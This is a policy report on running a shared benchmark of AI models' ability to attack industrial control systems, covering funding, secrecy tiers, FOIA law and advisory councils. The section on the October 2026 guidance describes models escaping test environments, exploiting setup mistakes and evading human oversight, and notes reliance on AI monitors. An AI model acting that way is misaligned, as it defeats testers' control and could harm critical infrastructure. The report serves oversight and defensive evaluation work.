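NIST's fingerprint test is a good model for combining public and secret material. *New ELFT Dataset* (2026) announced that NIST had added more than 2,000 unpublished prints of the kind left at crime scenes. The prints came from the same collection project as one of NIST's public databases, but from different people. NIST ran every active program on the new prints.

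An industrial owner could collect configuration files from, say, ten utilities, publish the files from five for practice, and keep the other five secret for testing. The split has to be by utility, because if the owner published half of each utility's files, a model could learn a utility's naming conventions from the public half and use them on the secret half.

Suitable data for new tests can be hard to get, even for NIST. It wanted tests using selfies and driving-licence scans but did not have access to the data, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. Utilities have stronger reasons than most organisations to keep their files private, so a lack of realistic data could slow an industrial benchmark as much as a lack of money.

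TREC has a useful way of getting rid of old tests. It is divided into tracks, each covering one kind of search, and every track must reapply each year to continue. A committee with members from government, industry and universities considers these applications alongside new proposals, and it usually has to end one track to make room for another. Ending a test is therefore a routine decision, and the people who want to keep it have to justify keeping it.

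An industrial benchmark could apply this rule to whole groups of tasks, such as those about substations. It would need to exempt the tasks that link one version to the next. Otherwise a committee that preferred new ideas could gradually remove those tasks, and scores could no longer be compared over time.

TREC's staffing would be harder to copy. Its track coordinators are volunteers, and each proposal must include a plan for marking without NIST's resources. Academics accept this partly because they can publish papers about the results. A control engineer who writes secret tasks can't publish them for years, if ever, and would probably expect to be paid.

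### Two interruptions in 2025

Even a well-run programme can stop if it loses its funding. This almost happened in April 2025 to CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, which MITRE has run since 1999 under a federal contract. On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that the money would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

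CISA extended its CVE program contract with MITRE by 11 months. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the expiring contract was worth $57.8 million and that CISA did not answer questions about what would happen after March 2026.

The catalogue never went offline, but the scare led members of its board to launch a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to make it more stable and independent. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* described rival organisations forming to replace the system. A similar split would harm a shared benchmark even if every rival did good work, because developers would again be reporting scores on different tests.

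Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home* expected the catalogue to move to the foundation eventually, but it had not done so by early 2026, when CISA was still the sponsor. According to the trade publication CSO, CVE's board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then. CISA described the programme as fully funded. The government fixed the immediate funding problem, but for most of a year users had little public assurance that it would.

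In October 2025, Congress failed to agree on funding and much of the government shut down for 43 days. NIST suspended its face and iris tests and stopped answering inquiries, as Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* reported. A developer that had given a civilian agency a model to test for 30 days at the start of the shutdown could have received it back untested. The NSA would probably have kept working, since shutdowns usually spare national security work, which is a practical reason to give it some role.

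### Who pays for upkeep

The cost of upkeep is mostly salaries. An owner that replaces 40 of its 80 tasks each year would need 60 drafts if one in three fails the checks. If each draft takes a specialist two weeks, that is 120 weeks of work, or between two and three full-time writers, plus the reviewers and the engineers who run the trials. These assumptions are rough, and tasks on physical equipment would take longer. Still, for simulated tasks the cost looks small beside the roughly $15 million that CAISSI had in 2026. Getting somebody to pay it every year is harder, because a new benchmark attracts more attention than another revision of an old one. Executive Order 14409, for example, provides no new money for maintaining the classified benchmark.

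Some evidence suggests that maintaining shared tests is worth the cost. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar NIST and its partners invested in TREC produced at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for researchers. The estimate may be generous, because NIST commissioned the study, which relied partly on a survey of researchers who used TREC. Much of the benefit also came from researchers reusing free test collections, which they couldn't do with held-out tasks. An industrial benchmark would have to justify its cost mainly through better decisions about releasing models and protecting plants, and the value of those is much harder to estimate in dollars.

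NIST's programmes already draw on support from several agencies. The Defense Department co-sponsors TREC, and its research agency, DARPA, paid for the first data set. In a report on its face tests, NIST thanks the customs agency for its support and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security for images. Agencies contribute because they use the results. For the same reason, the Energy Department might pay for tasks on substations and CISA for tasks on water systems.

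Having several sponsors would make a total loss of funding less likely but partial losses more common. Suppose each sponsor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. With one sponsor, the benchmark has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With three sponsors who contribute equally and decide independently, that chance falls to 0.1%, but there is a 27% chance that at least one leaves. The owner would need a reserve large enough to replace one sponsor's share for a year.

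The sponsors would also have to be independent of one another. NIST, CISA and the Energy Department all depend on Congress, and a shutdown could stop their payments at the same time. A contribution from Britain, or from a fund that utilities and AI developers paid into, would protect the benchmark better than a third American agency. Developers could also pay to run their own models, since the cost is small and gives them little leverage, but the salaries of the people who write and check the tasks should come from somewhere else.

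More sponsors would mean more opinions about what the benchmark should include. The Energy Department might want to keep an old substation task because it paid for it, while CISA might want the space for a new task about pumps. The funding agreement should give the owner the final decision on retiring tasks. It should also let the owner keep using data a sponsor supplied for a fixed number of years after that sponsor leaves, so that a departure doesn't remove the tasks that link one version of the benchmark to the next.

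## Secrecy, access and publication

A utility that provides its network plans for a benchmark will want to know who can read them, and a developer will want to know who can see its model's score. Outsiders have little reason to trust a score from a test they can't inspect. Only some of a benchmark's material would help an attacker, so the owner can publish part of the benchmark and withhold the rest.

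### What would help an attacker

The record of a successful run is probably the most dangerous item. It contains every command in order and the equipment's replies, so someone with similar equipment could repeat the attack. The record of a failed run may contain most of the same steps. Either record also reveals the task, which could contaminate later tests.

Details of real plants stay dangerous longer than those of offices, because the plants' controllers often go unpatched for years. Attackers could exploit a published weakness in a pumping station for a decade.

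The harness is a harder case because a second team needs it to repeat the test, but a good one, such as CritBench's set of industrial tools, could also help an attacker. An owner could publish the general-purpose part of a harness and describe the industrial tools without releasing them.

An owner can safely publish its methods, scoring rules, kinds of task and overall scores. For example, a utility can learn something from a result such as "the model changed a device's state in 12 of 20 attempts", but an intruder would learn almost nothing from it. The owner should always give the number of tasks and attempts so that readers can work out the margin of error.

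Scores can still reveal too much when the groups of tasks are small. If a benchmark has one task about gas compressors, the score for gas compressors shows whether the model solved it. Withdrawing a single task can also show this. If a model's total goes from 40 of 80 to 39 of 79, the model had solved the withdrawn task. The owner can prevent this by merging small groups and replacing tasks in batches.

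### The legal categories

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request records from a federal agency, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Four categories of protected information matter for a benchmark.

| Category | What it could cover | Who may see it | Effect on public records requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Tasks based on intelligence about foreign attackers | People with a clearance and a need to know | Exempt from FOIA |
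| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Sensitive tasks, answers and transcripts | People with a lawful government purpose | The label alone has none |
| Protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) | Plans, weaknesses and test results that a utility gives CISA | Officials who protect infrastructure, their contractors, Congress and its auditors | Exempt from federal, state and local laws |
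| Critical electric infrastructure information (CEII) | Detailed designs and weaknesses of the power grid | The facility's owner, federal employees and vetted outsiders | Exempt from federal, state, local and tribal laws |

The Code of Federal Regulations defines classified information by reference to a 2009 executive order and the Atomic Energy Act. The tasks under Executive Order 14409 belong in this category. Classification gives the strongest protection, but it can prevent the people who could fix a weakness from learning about it, because few small utilities are likely to employ anyone with a clearance.

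CUI is a general label for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. PCII and CEII are two types. When someone requests a record marked as CUI, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to apply the disclosure law and ignore the label. If NIST marked its held-out tasks as CUI, it would still need an exemption to withhold them. A cooperative research agreement like the one behind DualChem could provide one for up to five years.

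CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* describes a legislative proposal that would let the defence secretary withhold controlled unclassified information (CUI). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so unclassified material about the agency's AI tests could become harder to obtain.

A utility can get PCII protection by voluntarily giving CISA information that isn't normally public and stating that it expects protection. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, security test results can qualify, and protection begins when CISA receives them. Agencies can't use the information for unrelated regulation, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison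 and dismissal.

These terms make it easier for a utility to admit that a model could open its circuit breakers. They could also protect a company that deserves to be sued. If an equipment supplier submitted an embarrassing test result, the limit on civil lawsuits would also cover the supplier's own copies. Exempting such information from FOIA caused debate when Congress was considering the Homeland Security Act in 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

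PCII covers only information that somebody submits. A score that NIST calculates itself probably wouldn't qualify, even if the test used a utility's protected plans, so NIST could publish the score as long as it didn't identify the utility.

CEII covers energy, so it could protect a task about a transmission substation but not one about a chlorine pump. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), CEII includes engineering details that could help someone plan an attack, but not the mere location of a facility. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the Energy Department each run a version of the scheme. The department's rule, which FindLaw reproduces, binds its contractors and extends to information that the department generates. A national laboratory's own findings about grid equipment could therefore qualify, whereas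 information must be submitted to qualify as PCII. A CEII designation lasts for up to five years unless an official renews it, while PCII has no fixed expiry date.

### Three tiers of access

No shared benchmark for industrial attacks appears to combine these categories yet, but an owner could use them to set up three tiers.

- The public tier would contain the method, the scores with their margins of error, a log of changes, practice tasks and retired tasks.
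- The controlled tier would contain the live tasks about invented plants, with their answers, industrial tools and transcripts. Vetted testers could use it.
- The restricted tier would contain tasks based on real facilities or secret intelligence. Only the host's authorised staff, the agencies concerned and the operator of the facility could see them.

It could work as follows.

1. The writer of each task keeps the sensitive parts separate and drafts a public description of the rest. FERC and the Energy Department already ask for a redacted public version of CEII where this is practical.
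2. The owner assigns the task to a tier and records a reason and a review date. Without this step, officials would probably drift towards the restricted tier, since they can get into trouble for a leak but rarely for too much secrecy.
3. Outside testers apply for access to the controlled tier. FERC's procedure for CEII would need few changes. Applicants explain what they need, why they can't do the work without it and how long they need it, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official weighs the need against the sensitivity, and rejected applicants can appeal. FERC verifies each person once per calendar year, so regular users don't have to start again with every request.
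4. Approved testers bring their models and harness to the host's isolated network and leave with the scores. The tasks stay with the host, which logs who has opened them.
5. The owner publishes the scores by a date fixed before the test, so a disappointing result can't wait indefinitely for approval.

An AI developer should learn its own model's score early but shouldn't see the tasks. If the developer disputes the score, an independent reviewer could check the test transcript at the host's site and report back.

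Under FERC's rule, a facility's owner can get most information about its own facility without going through the usual request procedure. A benchmark's access rules should include a similar exception for operators, because a water utility shouldn't have to prove a need to know before it can learn that a model can stop its pumps.

### One result in each tier

Suppose an electricity cooperative gives CISA the configuration files for a substation as PCII. CISA confirms that a national laboratory is working to protect infrastructure, and the laboratory's engineers sign non-disclosure agreements. They build a copy of the substation, and a model opens a breaker in 14 of 20 attempts by using an account whose password nobody had changed. (The substation and the scores are invented.)

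This result starts in the restricted tier. The cooperative hears about it within days and changes the password. CISA can warn other users of the same equipment, or the public, as long as it protects the cooperative's identity.

The task writers then invent a substation with a different layout but a similar weakness. This version goes into the controlled tier, where the model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. A second laboratory gets 9 successes in 20. The gap is 15 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 31 points, so there is no sign that either laboratory made a mistake.

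The two laboratories' results average about 53%. In the public tier, this average is one of twelve task results that make up the score for changing the state of a substation device. If the average for all twelve tasks is 48%, the margin of error is at most about 28 points. Readers learn that the model is a real but unreliable threat to substations without learning anything about the password.

A journalist who requested every record of the test would probably get the method and the score, which were already public. The cooperative's files would be exempt. The records of the invented substation could be withheld only if an exemption covered them, which is less certain. Two years later, the owner would retire the invented substation task and publish it. The copy of the real substation would stay protected unless the cooperative agreed to release it.

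### Finding mistakes in a secret test

The main objection to secrecy is that people outside the test would see only the final number, so they couldn't find mistakes like CritBench's mismatched averages.

Gupta and Reddie add that even invited evaluators may see too little if a company controls their access, because the company can influence what they examine. The two also warn that industry-funded safety benchmarks can become "transparency theater", in which large companies grade themselves. A reviewer of a secret benchmark should therefore get the raw transcripts and the scoring program as well as the owner's summary.

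One reply is to appoint a few reviewers with clearances. If they work independently, three careful reviewers who each have a 50% chance of noticing a particular mistake would catch it 88% of the time. A hundred casual readers with a 2% chance each would catch it 87% of the time. A small group can therefore replace a large audience, but only if its members are thorough and don't all tend to miss the same mistakes, as three former colleagues from one agency might. At least one reviewer should be a control engineer, since a security specialist may not notice that a simulated pump behaves impossibly.

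Reviewers also need somewhere to take a complaint. The PCII rules let federal employees share protected information with Congress and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office. That permission does not mention contractors, who employ nearly all the staff of the national laboratories. *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that a November order requires companies to report congressional requests and withhold what the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. If the order covers the firms that run the laboratories, a laboratory reviewer might find it hard to tell Congress that a benchmark is wrong.

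Replication by a second laboratory is good at catching faults in one installation, such as a badly configured router, but it won't catch a wrong answer key that both laboratories share. The second laboratory should therefore sometimes build its own version from the written description. Small replications also miss small faults. With 20 attempts each, two laboratories' results could differ by 30 percentage points by chance. Narrowing the margin of error to 15 points would take about 85 attempts each, which is manageable in simulation but slow on a physical plant.

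The owner could also publish the full records after a delay, perhaps once suppliers have fixed the weaknesses involved. Officials would already have decided on the model by then, so publication would mainly help with future tests. To show that nobody had altered the records in the meantime, the owner could publish a cryptographic hash of them on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Once the records were published, anyone could recalculate the hash and check that it matched.

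Publishing retired tasks lets outsiders estimate how many of the live ones are faulty. If they found mistakes in 3 of 20 retired tasks, they would estimate that 15% of the live tasks had similar mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%. The estimate is reliable only if the retired tasks are typical of the live ones. If the owner retired tasks because they were faulty, the benchmark would look worse than it is, so the owner should choose some of the 20 for retirement at random and say which ones.

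Publishing retired tasks seems the best of these remedies for the controlled tier because it lets people whom the owner didn't choose check them. Restricted tasks may never become public, so checking them depends on cleared reviewers and a second laboratory. Officials should give restricted tasks less weight until both have checked them.

### Training attackers and models

Besides contaminating later scores, a public industrial benchmark could make models better at cyberattacks. It would include a simulated plant and a program that marks each attempt, and developers need both to train a model by trial and error. A model that practised on the plant thousands of times might become better at attacking other plants. Its higher score on held-out tasks would then reflect a real increase in skill that the benchmark had helped to cause.

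This risk depends on what the owner publishes. CritBench's imitation substation device is already public, so publishing another simple simulator would add little risk. A realistic simulation of a working water plant, including its safety system and its operators' usual responses, would be much more valuable for training because few people outside the industry could build one. The owner should keep such a simulation private even if the plant is invented.

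Human attackers would learn less from a simple public task than from a real weakness. MITRE already publishes a catalogue of industrial attack techniques, which defenders use. Public practice tasks would help utilities check whether their alarms work. They would help small utilities most, because these are the least likely to have staff with time to apply for controlled access. Some private owners, including Irregular, keep all their tasks secret, so these utilities cannot practise with them.

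A public score might help an attacker choose a model, but attackers can already consult Booz Allen's published ranking of models' general hacking ability or try several models themselves. If a closed model scores dangerously high, a short delay in publication could give its developer time to add safeguards. When anyone can download a model, nobody can add safeguards to the copies already downloaded. Delaying its score would mostly leave utilities uninformed, so the test's owner should publish such scores promptly.

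### The October 2026 guidance

Rules about access are of limited use if a model can escape the test environment, which has happened. On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and CAISSI issued voluntary joint guidance on preventing and handling such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing these environments.

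NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Testers should give a model only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and route any traffic through a monitored gateway. They should be able to stop the model quickly. The agencies tell testers to expect models to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

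In this guidance, an incident is a significant action that nobody instructed the model to take and that breaks the limits of its task or weakens human oversight. One example is a model moving physical equipment without authorisation. Near misses count separately, as warnings of gaps in the controls. The definition suits industrial tests, where instructions to attack one pump don't cover damage to the pump next to it.

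Some of the practices need adapting for a physical plant. The agencies recommend discarding test infrastructure after one use, which is easy with a simulated network but expensive with real controllers. A laboratory would instead have to reset each device and check that the model had left nothing behind. Stopping a model quickly could also be dangerous if it had just set a dosing pump to full speed, so the emergency procedure should put the equipment in a safe state as well as cut off the model.

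The agencies also recommend having both people and AI models test the controls before anyone relies on them. They would allow AI models to do this testing only where an action outside the agreed limits couldn't harm critical systems. A test plant with a live connection to a real grid would not meet that condition.

The guidance encourages developers to work with outside auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, and should use established security firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI models to monitor tests because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. It also asks executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a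 project after learning about the risks.

A shared benchmark needs one check that a model can't escape and another that the benchmark measures industrial skill, because the first doesn't establish the second. People from different firms may do the two checks. A security company could inspect the network without seeing the tasks, while a control engineer could review the tasks in the controlled tier.

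The last three practices in the guidance are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. An owner could describe an incident during a secret test without revealing the tasks, so secrecy is a weak excuse for not reporting it. The guidance is voluntary, but the owner of a shared benchmark could require users to follow it as a condition of access.

Australia published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November. It is narrower than the American document and concentrates on tests of cyber skills, including those in which testers have reduced or disabled a model's safeguards. It recommends rehearsing the emergency shutdown and using short-lived credentials that testers can revoke quickly. The American guidance recommends stating the task's limits clearly in the model's instructions, but the Australian guidance warns testers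 not to rely on instructions or built-in safeguards alone. This warning matters especially in an industrial test, where testers instruct the model to attack.

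## Advisory bodies, infrastructure operators and outside oversight

The people who run power grids and waterworks know which failures would take longest to repair and whether the plant described in a test task could exist. Benchmark owners often lack this knowledge, which governments usually get from advisory bodies. In 2025 the Trump administration closed or emptied several bodies that could have supplied it, and has rebuilt only some of them.

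### What advisers can add to a benchmark

Somebody has to decide which sectors to test first. If an owner divided 80 tasks equally among the sixteen critical sectors, each would get five, and the 95% margin of error on a 50% score would be about 44 percentage points. Using 20 tasks in each of four sectors would reduce the margin to about 22 points, but the other twelve sectors would not be tested. Advisers can base that choice on facts that an AI company or an intelligence agency may not have. For example, waterworks staff may be able to dose chlorine by hand for a few days, while a utility that loses a large transformer can wait more than a year for a new one.

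Advisers can also check whether tasks are realistic, and the owner can estimate how many faults the advisers miss. Suppose two engineers separately review the same draft tasks. One finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 faults on both lists. If the engineers work independently and every fault is equally easy to spot, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. Engineers with similar training tend to notice the same faults, which makes this estimate too low. The reviewers should therefore come from different backgrounds.

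Operators often hear early about changes to their equipment. If a supplier plans to connect its controllers to a cloud service, the utilities buying them may know a year before the people who write the test tasks.

An advisory body can't run the tests, because it normally has no models, plant or engineers of its own. It also can't make a developer submit a model or the owner retire a bad task. The owner could give the advice more weight by promising to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 60 days.

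Operators also have their own interests. An equipment supplier might steer the benchmark away from its own products, and a utility might play down a weakness that could lead to new regulation. One precaution is to ask operators which outcomes they fear instead of asking them to propose tasks. A water utility could say that it most fears losing disinfection for a day without noticing. Task writers would then work out how an attacker might cause that, and a few vetted engineers from other companies would check the result. The utility would influence what the benchmark measures without seeing the held-out tasks or protecting a particular supplier.

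### The law on advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups that the federal government sets up or uses to get collective advice from outsiders. Each committee needs a charter, and its members must represent a fair balance of views. It must announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its papers available. An agency can close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets.

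Balanced membership matters a great deal for an attack benchmark, because AI developers benefit from low scores and security companies from alarming ones. The law makes it harder for either group to fill every seat on an advisory body, though it doesn't remove their interests.

Open meetings are more of a problem, because an operator won't describe an unpatched controller in public. The Homeland Security Act therefore lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a committee from the 1972 law. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA official in CyberScoop, explains that an exempt committee can meet privately and at short notice, choose members for expertise rather than balance, and skip the law's public record-keeping. The Freedom of Information Act still applies to the committee's records, although many people assume the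 exemption covers that too.

The power belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), so a NIST or Energy Department committee couldn't rely on it. NIST could still hold a public session about methods and a closed one about sensitive tasks. Alternatively, it could consult experts individually, since the law covers advice that a group gives collectively. That would be quicker, but the public would be less likely to find out who had given what advice.

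### The bodies that might serve

Several existing bodies have some claim to the work, though none exists to oversee AI tests.

The National Infrastructure Advisory Council advises the president, through the Secretary of Homeland Security, on the security of the critical sectors, so it is a natural place to discuss priorities among sectors. Public participation can be limited, even under the open-meetings law. A meeting notice in the Federal Register (2023) allotted ten minutes for public comment and up to three minutes per speaker, enough for about three people. The council exists by executive order, and the 2023 order that continued it ran only until September 2025.

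CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis. According to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee Charter* (2023), Congress provided for it in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and it operates under the advisory committee law. The committee can still be left without members, as happened in January 2025, when DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

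By law, NIST's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board reserves at least one seat for the NSA and reports each year to the NSA's director and Congress, among others. Its advice about a NIST benchmark would therefore reach the people who run the classified one. But the board mainly deals with the security of federal computer systems, so it would need help with industrial equipment such as pumps and relays.

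| Body | Possible contribution | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| National Infrastructure Advisory Council | Priorities among sectors | Depends on the president to renew it |
| CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee | Advice on how CISA uses the results | DHS can leave it without members |
| NIST's Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board | Review of methods, with a link to the NSA | Concentrates on federal computer systems |
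| Energy Department's Electricity Advisory Committee | Advice on the grid and new equipment | Covers only electricity |
| Sector coordinating councils | Realism checks and operators' priorities | CISA now approves their members |
| Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Warning of new attacks on utilities | Shares information, and doesn't represent the public |

The electricity centre in the last row belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces reliability standards. The centre keeps its information separate from enforcement so that utilities will report problems. A benchmark needs a similar separation, because utilities would probably say less about a draft task if they thought a regulator would read their comments.

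Operators are also organising themselves. Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in May 2026, and that its biggest goal is to change how the US plans for a major cyber crisis. A private coalition can send its views to a benchmark's owner without a government charter. But it doesn't have to include small utilities or publish its discussions, so the owner shouldn't assume it represents all operators.

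### The closures of 2025

In January 2025, DHS also dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts it had announced in its *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). The board investigated major incidents after the fact, and in 2024 it publicly blamed Microsoft for security failures that had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. The board was examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks when DHS dismissed its members.

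A similar board could help keep a benchmark accurate. If a model scored low on water tasks and an attacker then used it to damage a waterworks, the board could find out whether the benchmark had missed a skill, used weak tools or measured something else. An advisory committee that only reviews tasks in advance never gets that evidence. However, the old board could not compel companies to give it information, and a new one with the same powers would need the utility, the developer and the benchmark's owner to cooperate voluntarily.

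In March 2025, DHS Secretary Kristi Noem ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). DHS had created it in 2006 as a legal framework for private meetings between each sector's operators and officials. Its charter, published by CISA (2023), relied on the Homeland Security Act's exemption from the advisory committee law.

Without CIPAC, the sixteen sector councils could no longer give the government collective advice in private. Some sectors stopped discussing sensitive subjects with officials. The oil and gas industry, for example, withheld its cyber working group's findings, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD. Other channels stayed open, including the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and the Energy Department's Energy Threat Analysis Center, but CyberScoop's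 commentator doubts that any of them replaced the councils as a steady forum. Executive Order 14409 came out near the end of this gap, which lasted more than 15 months. The agencies therefore began work on the classified benchmark without a working version of their main forum for consulting operators.

### ANCHOR-CI

On 1 July 2026, DHS replaced CIPAC with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. The notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, again uses the exemption from the advisory committee law. The meetings are closed, but CISA must post an agenda for each one, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and technology professionals.

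ANCHOR-CI has four kinds of council. Sector councils continue the old arrangement, and regional councils bring together operators in one part of the country. Cross-sector councils handle problems that affect several sectors, and industry councils are for businesses that don't fit into one sector. CyberScoop's commentator suggests that CISA could set up a cross-sector council on AI threats and an industry council on OT with equipment makers, software suppliers and operators. The two councils would have much of the expertise that an industrial benchmark needs.

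The new system gives CISA more control. Under CIPAC, the sector councils mostly chose their own members. Now the agencies responsible for each sector can recommend members, but CISA's director approves them and can remove them. FDD sees advantages in this because CISA can assemble a group faster and include companies whose failure would do the most damage. CISA's advisory committee pointed out in 2022 that some sectors were much less able than others to support national work on risk. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a cross-sector nonprofit, worries that federal control could reduce the independence that made the councils useful for frank discussion.

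That worry is stronger for the classified benchmark than for most subjects, because CISA is one of the three agencies that build it. A council whose members the CISA director can dismiss at will can help those agencies, but it isn't well placed to criticise them publicly. Fixed terms would help, as would letting each sector nominate its own members. FDD recommends sector nominations, published eligibility rules and an explanation of CISA's choices.

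Smart Cities Dive reports that each council must include members of different sizes and from different places, and that regional councils must represent rural operators. The same rule would suit a benchmark, but small utilities have few people to send to meetings, and the benchmark's owner may need to pay their travel and staff costs. The system will run for two years unless DHS renews it. Murray also notes that the founding notice leaves out many details in CIPAC's charter, including rules on ethics, meetings and record-keeping, which will presumably appear in later bylaws. Until they do, an operator can't be sure how a council would deal with a member who had a financial interest in a task.

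### What legal protection operators have

Sources disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI restored operators' legal protection. FDD writes that it preserves CIPAC's protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections and quotes complaints from the information-sharing centres for health care and water.

The two accounts probably refer to different things. Operators have regained the right to hold closed meetings and give collective advice without the duties of a public committee. But closing a meeting doesn't stop a regulator or customer from acting on what a company disclosed there. CIPAC's exemption clause exempted it only from the advisory committee law, so it is unclear how much protection from liability CIPAC provided.

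Much of that protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency with the same initials. Among other things, the law protects companies that monitor their networks for attacks and share what they find. A temporary extension keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Thirty-five industry groups back the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

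How much a lapse would affect a benchmark depends on what the owner asks operators to disclose. An operator can say that it most fears losing disinfection without much legal risk. Disclosing that its controllers still use the supplier's default password is riskier, and its lawyers might stop it if the law had lapsed. The owner could ask operators in council meetings which outcomes they fear most, and collect the sensitive details separately under the rules for protected infrastructure information. Task selection could then continue even if Congress missed the deadline.

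CISA's capacity is a more basic problem than the wording of its notices. The agency has lost roughly a third of its workforce and scaled back its help to operators, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026). An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, insisted in June that the agency was ready for a leading role in carrying out the executive order, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But CISA's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). Running four kinds of council takes staff, and checking attack tasks with those councils would take people who know both AI and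 control systems. CISA has lost experts in areas including AI security.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Its job includes coordinating the government's work with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how Clayton's role grew to include domestic technology and economic policy.

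The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) explains in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. The council could use the report to recommend an industrial benchmark and name an owner, though it hasn't announced any plan to do so. Because the council operates under the advisory committee law, outsiders may see more of its work than of the force's discussions.

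CISA was missing from the announcement and from later public discussion of the force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. Their concern is reasonable because CISA runs the operators' councils and the force has no comparable network. If the force asked utilities for their priorities through a new channel, it would duplicate ANCHOR-CI within months of its launch.

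CISA may still have a part in the work, despite its absence from public discussion. On 16 October, less than two weeks after Trump's announcement, it issued guidance with the NSA and CAISSI on AI testing environments. It also still has its formal role in the classified benchmark. But other departments are competing for responsibility in this area. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reports that Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war over any formal lead for AI security.

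On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage operators to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) also reports that Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Such reports could lead to new test tasks, especially if the standards required developers to record whether an incident involved industrial equipment.

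The force could settle disputes between agencies about who owns what, since it has the president's backing. But it would be a poor independent check on the classified benchmark. As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models meet the threshold. The vice chair comes from the NSA's parent department.

### Congress's auditors on measuring AI

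In *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reached nearly the same conclusion and added that AI's cyber abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

Both documents rely heavily on expert opinion, so their agreement is not itself a measurement, though it does match the state of the industrial tests. An advisory body could help the testers negotiate common rules.

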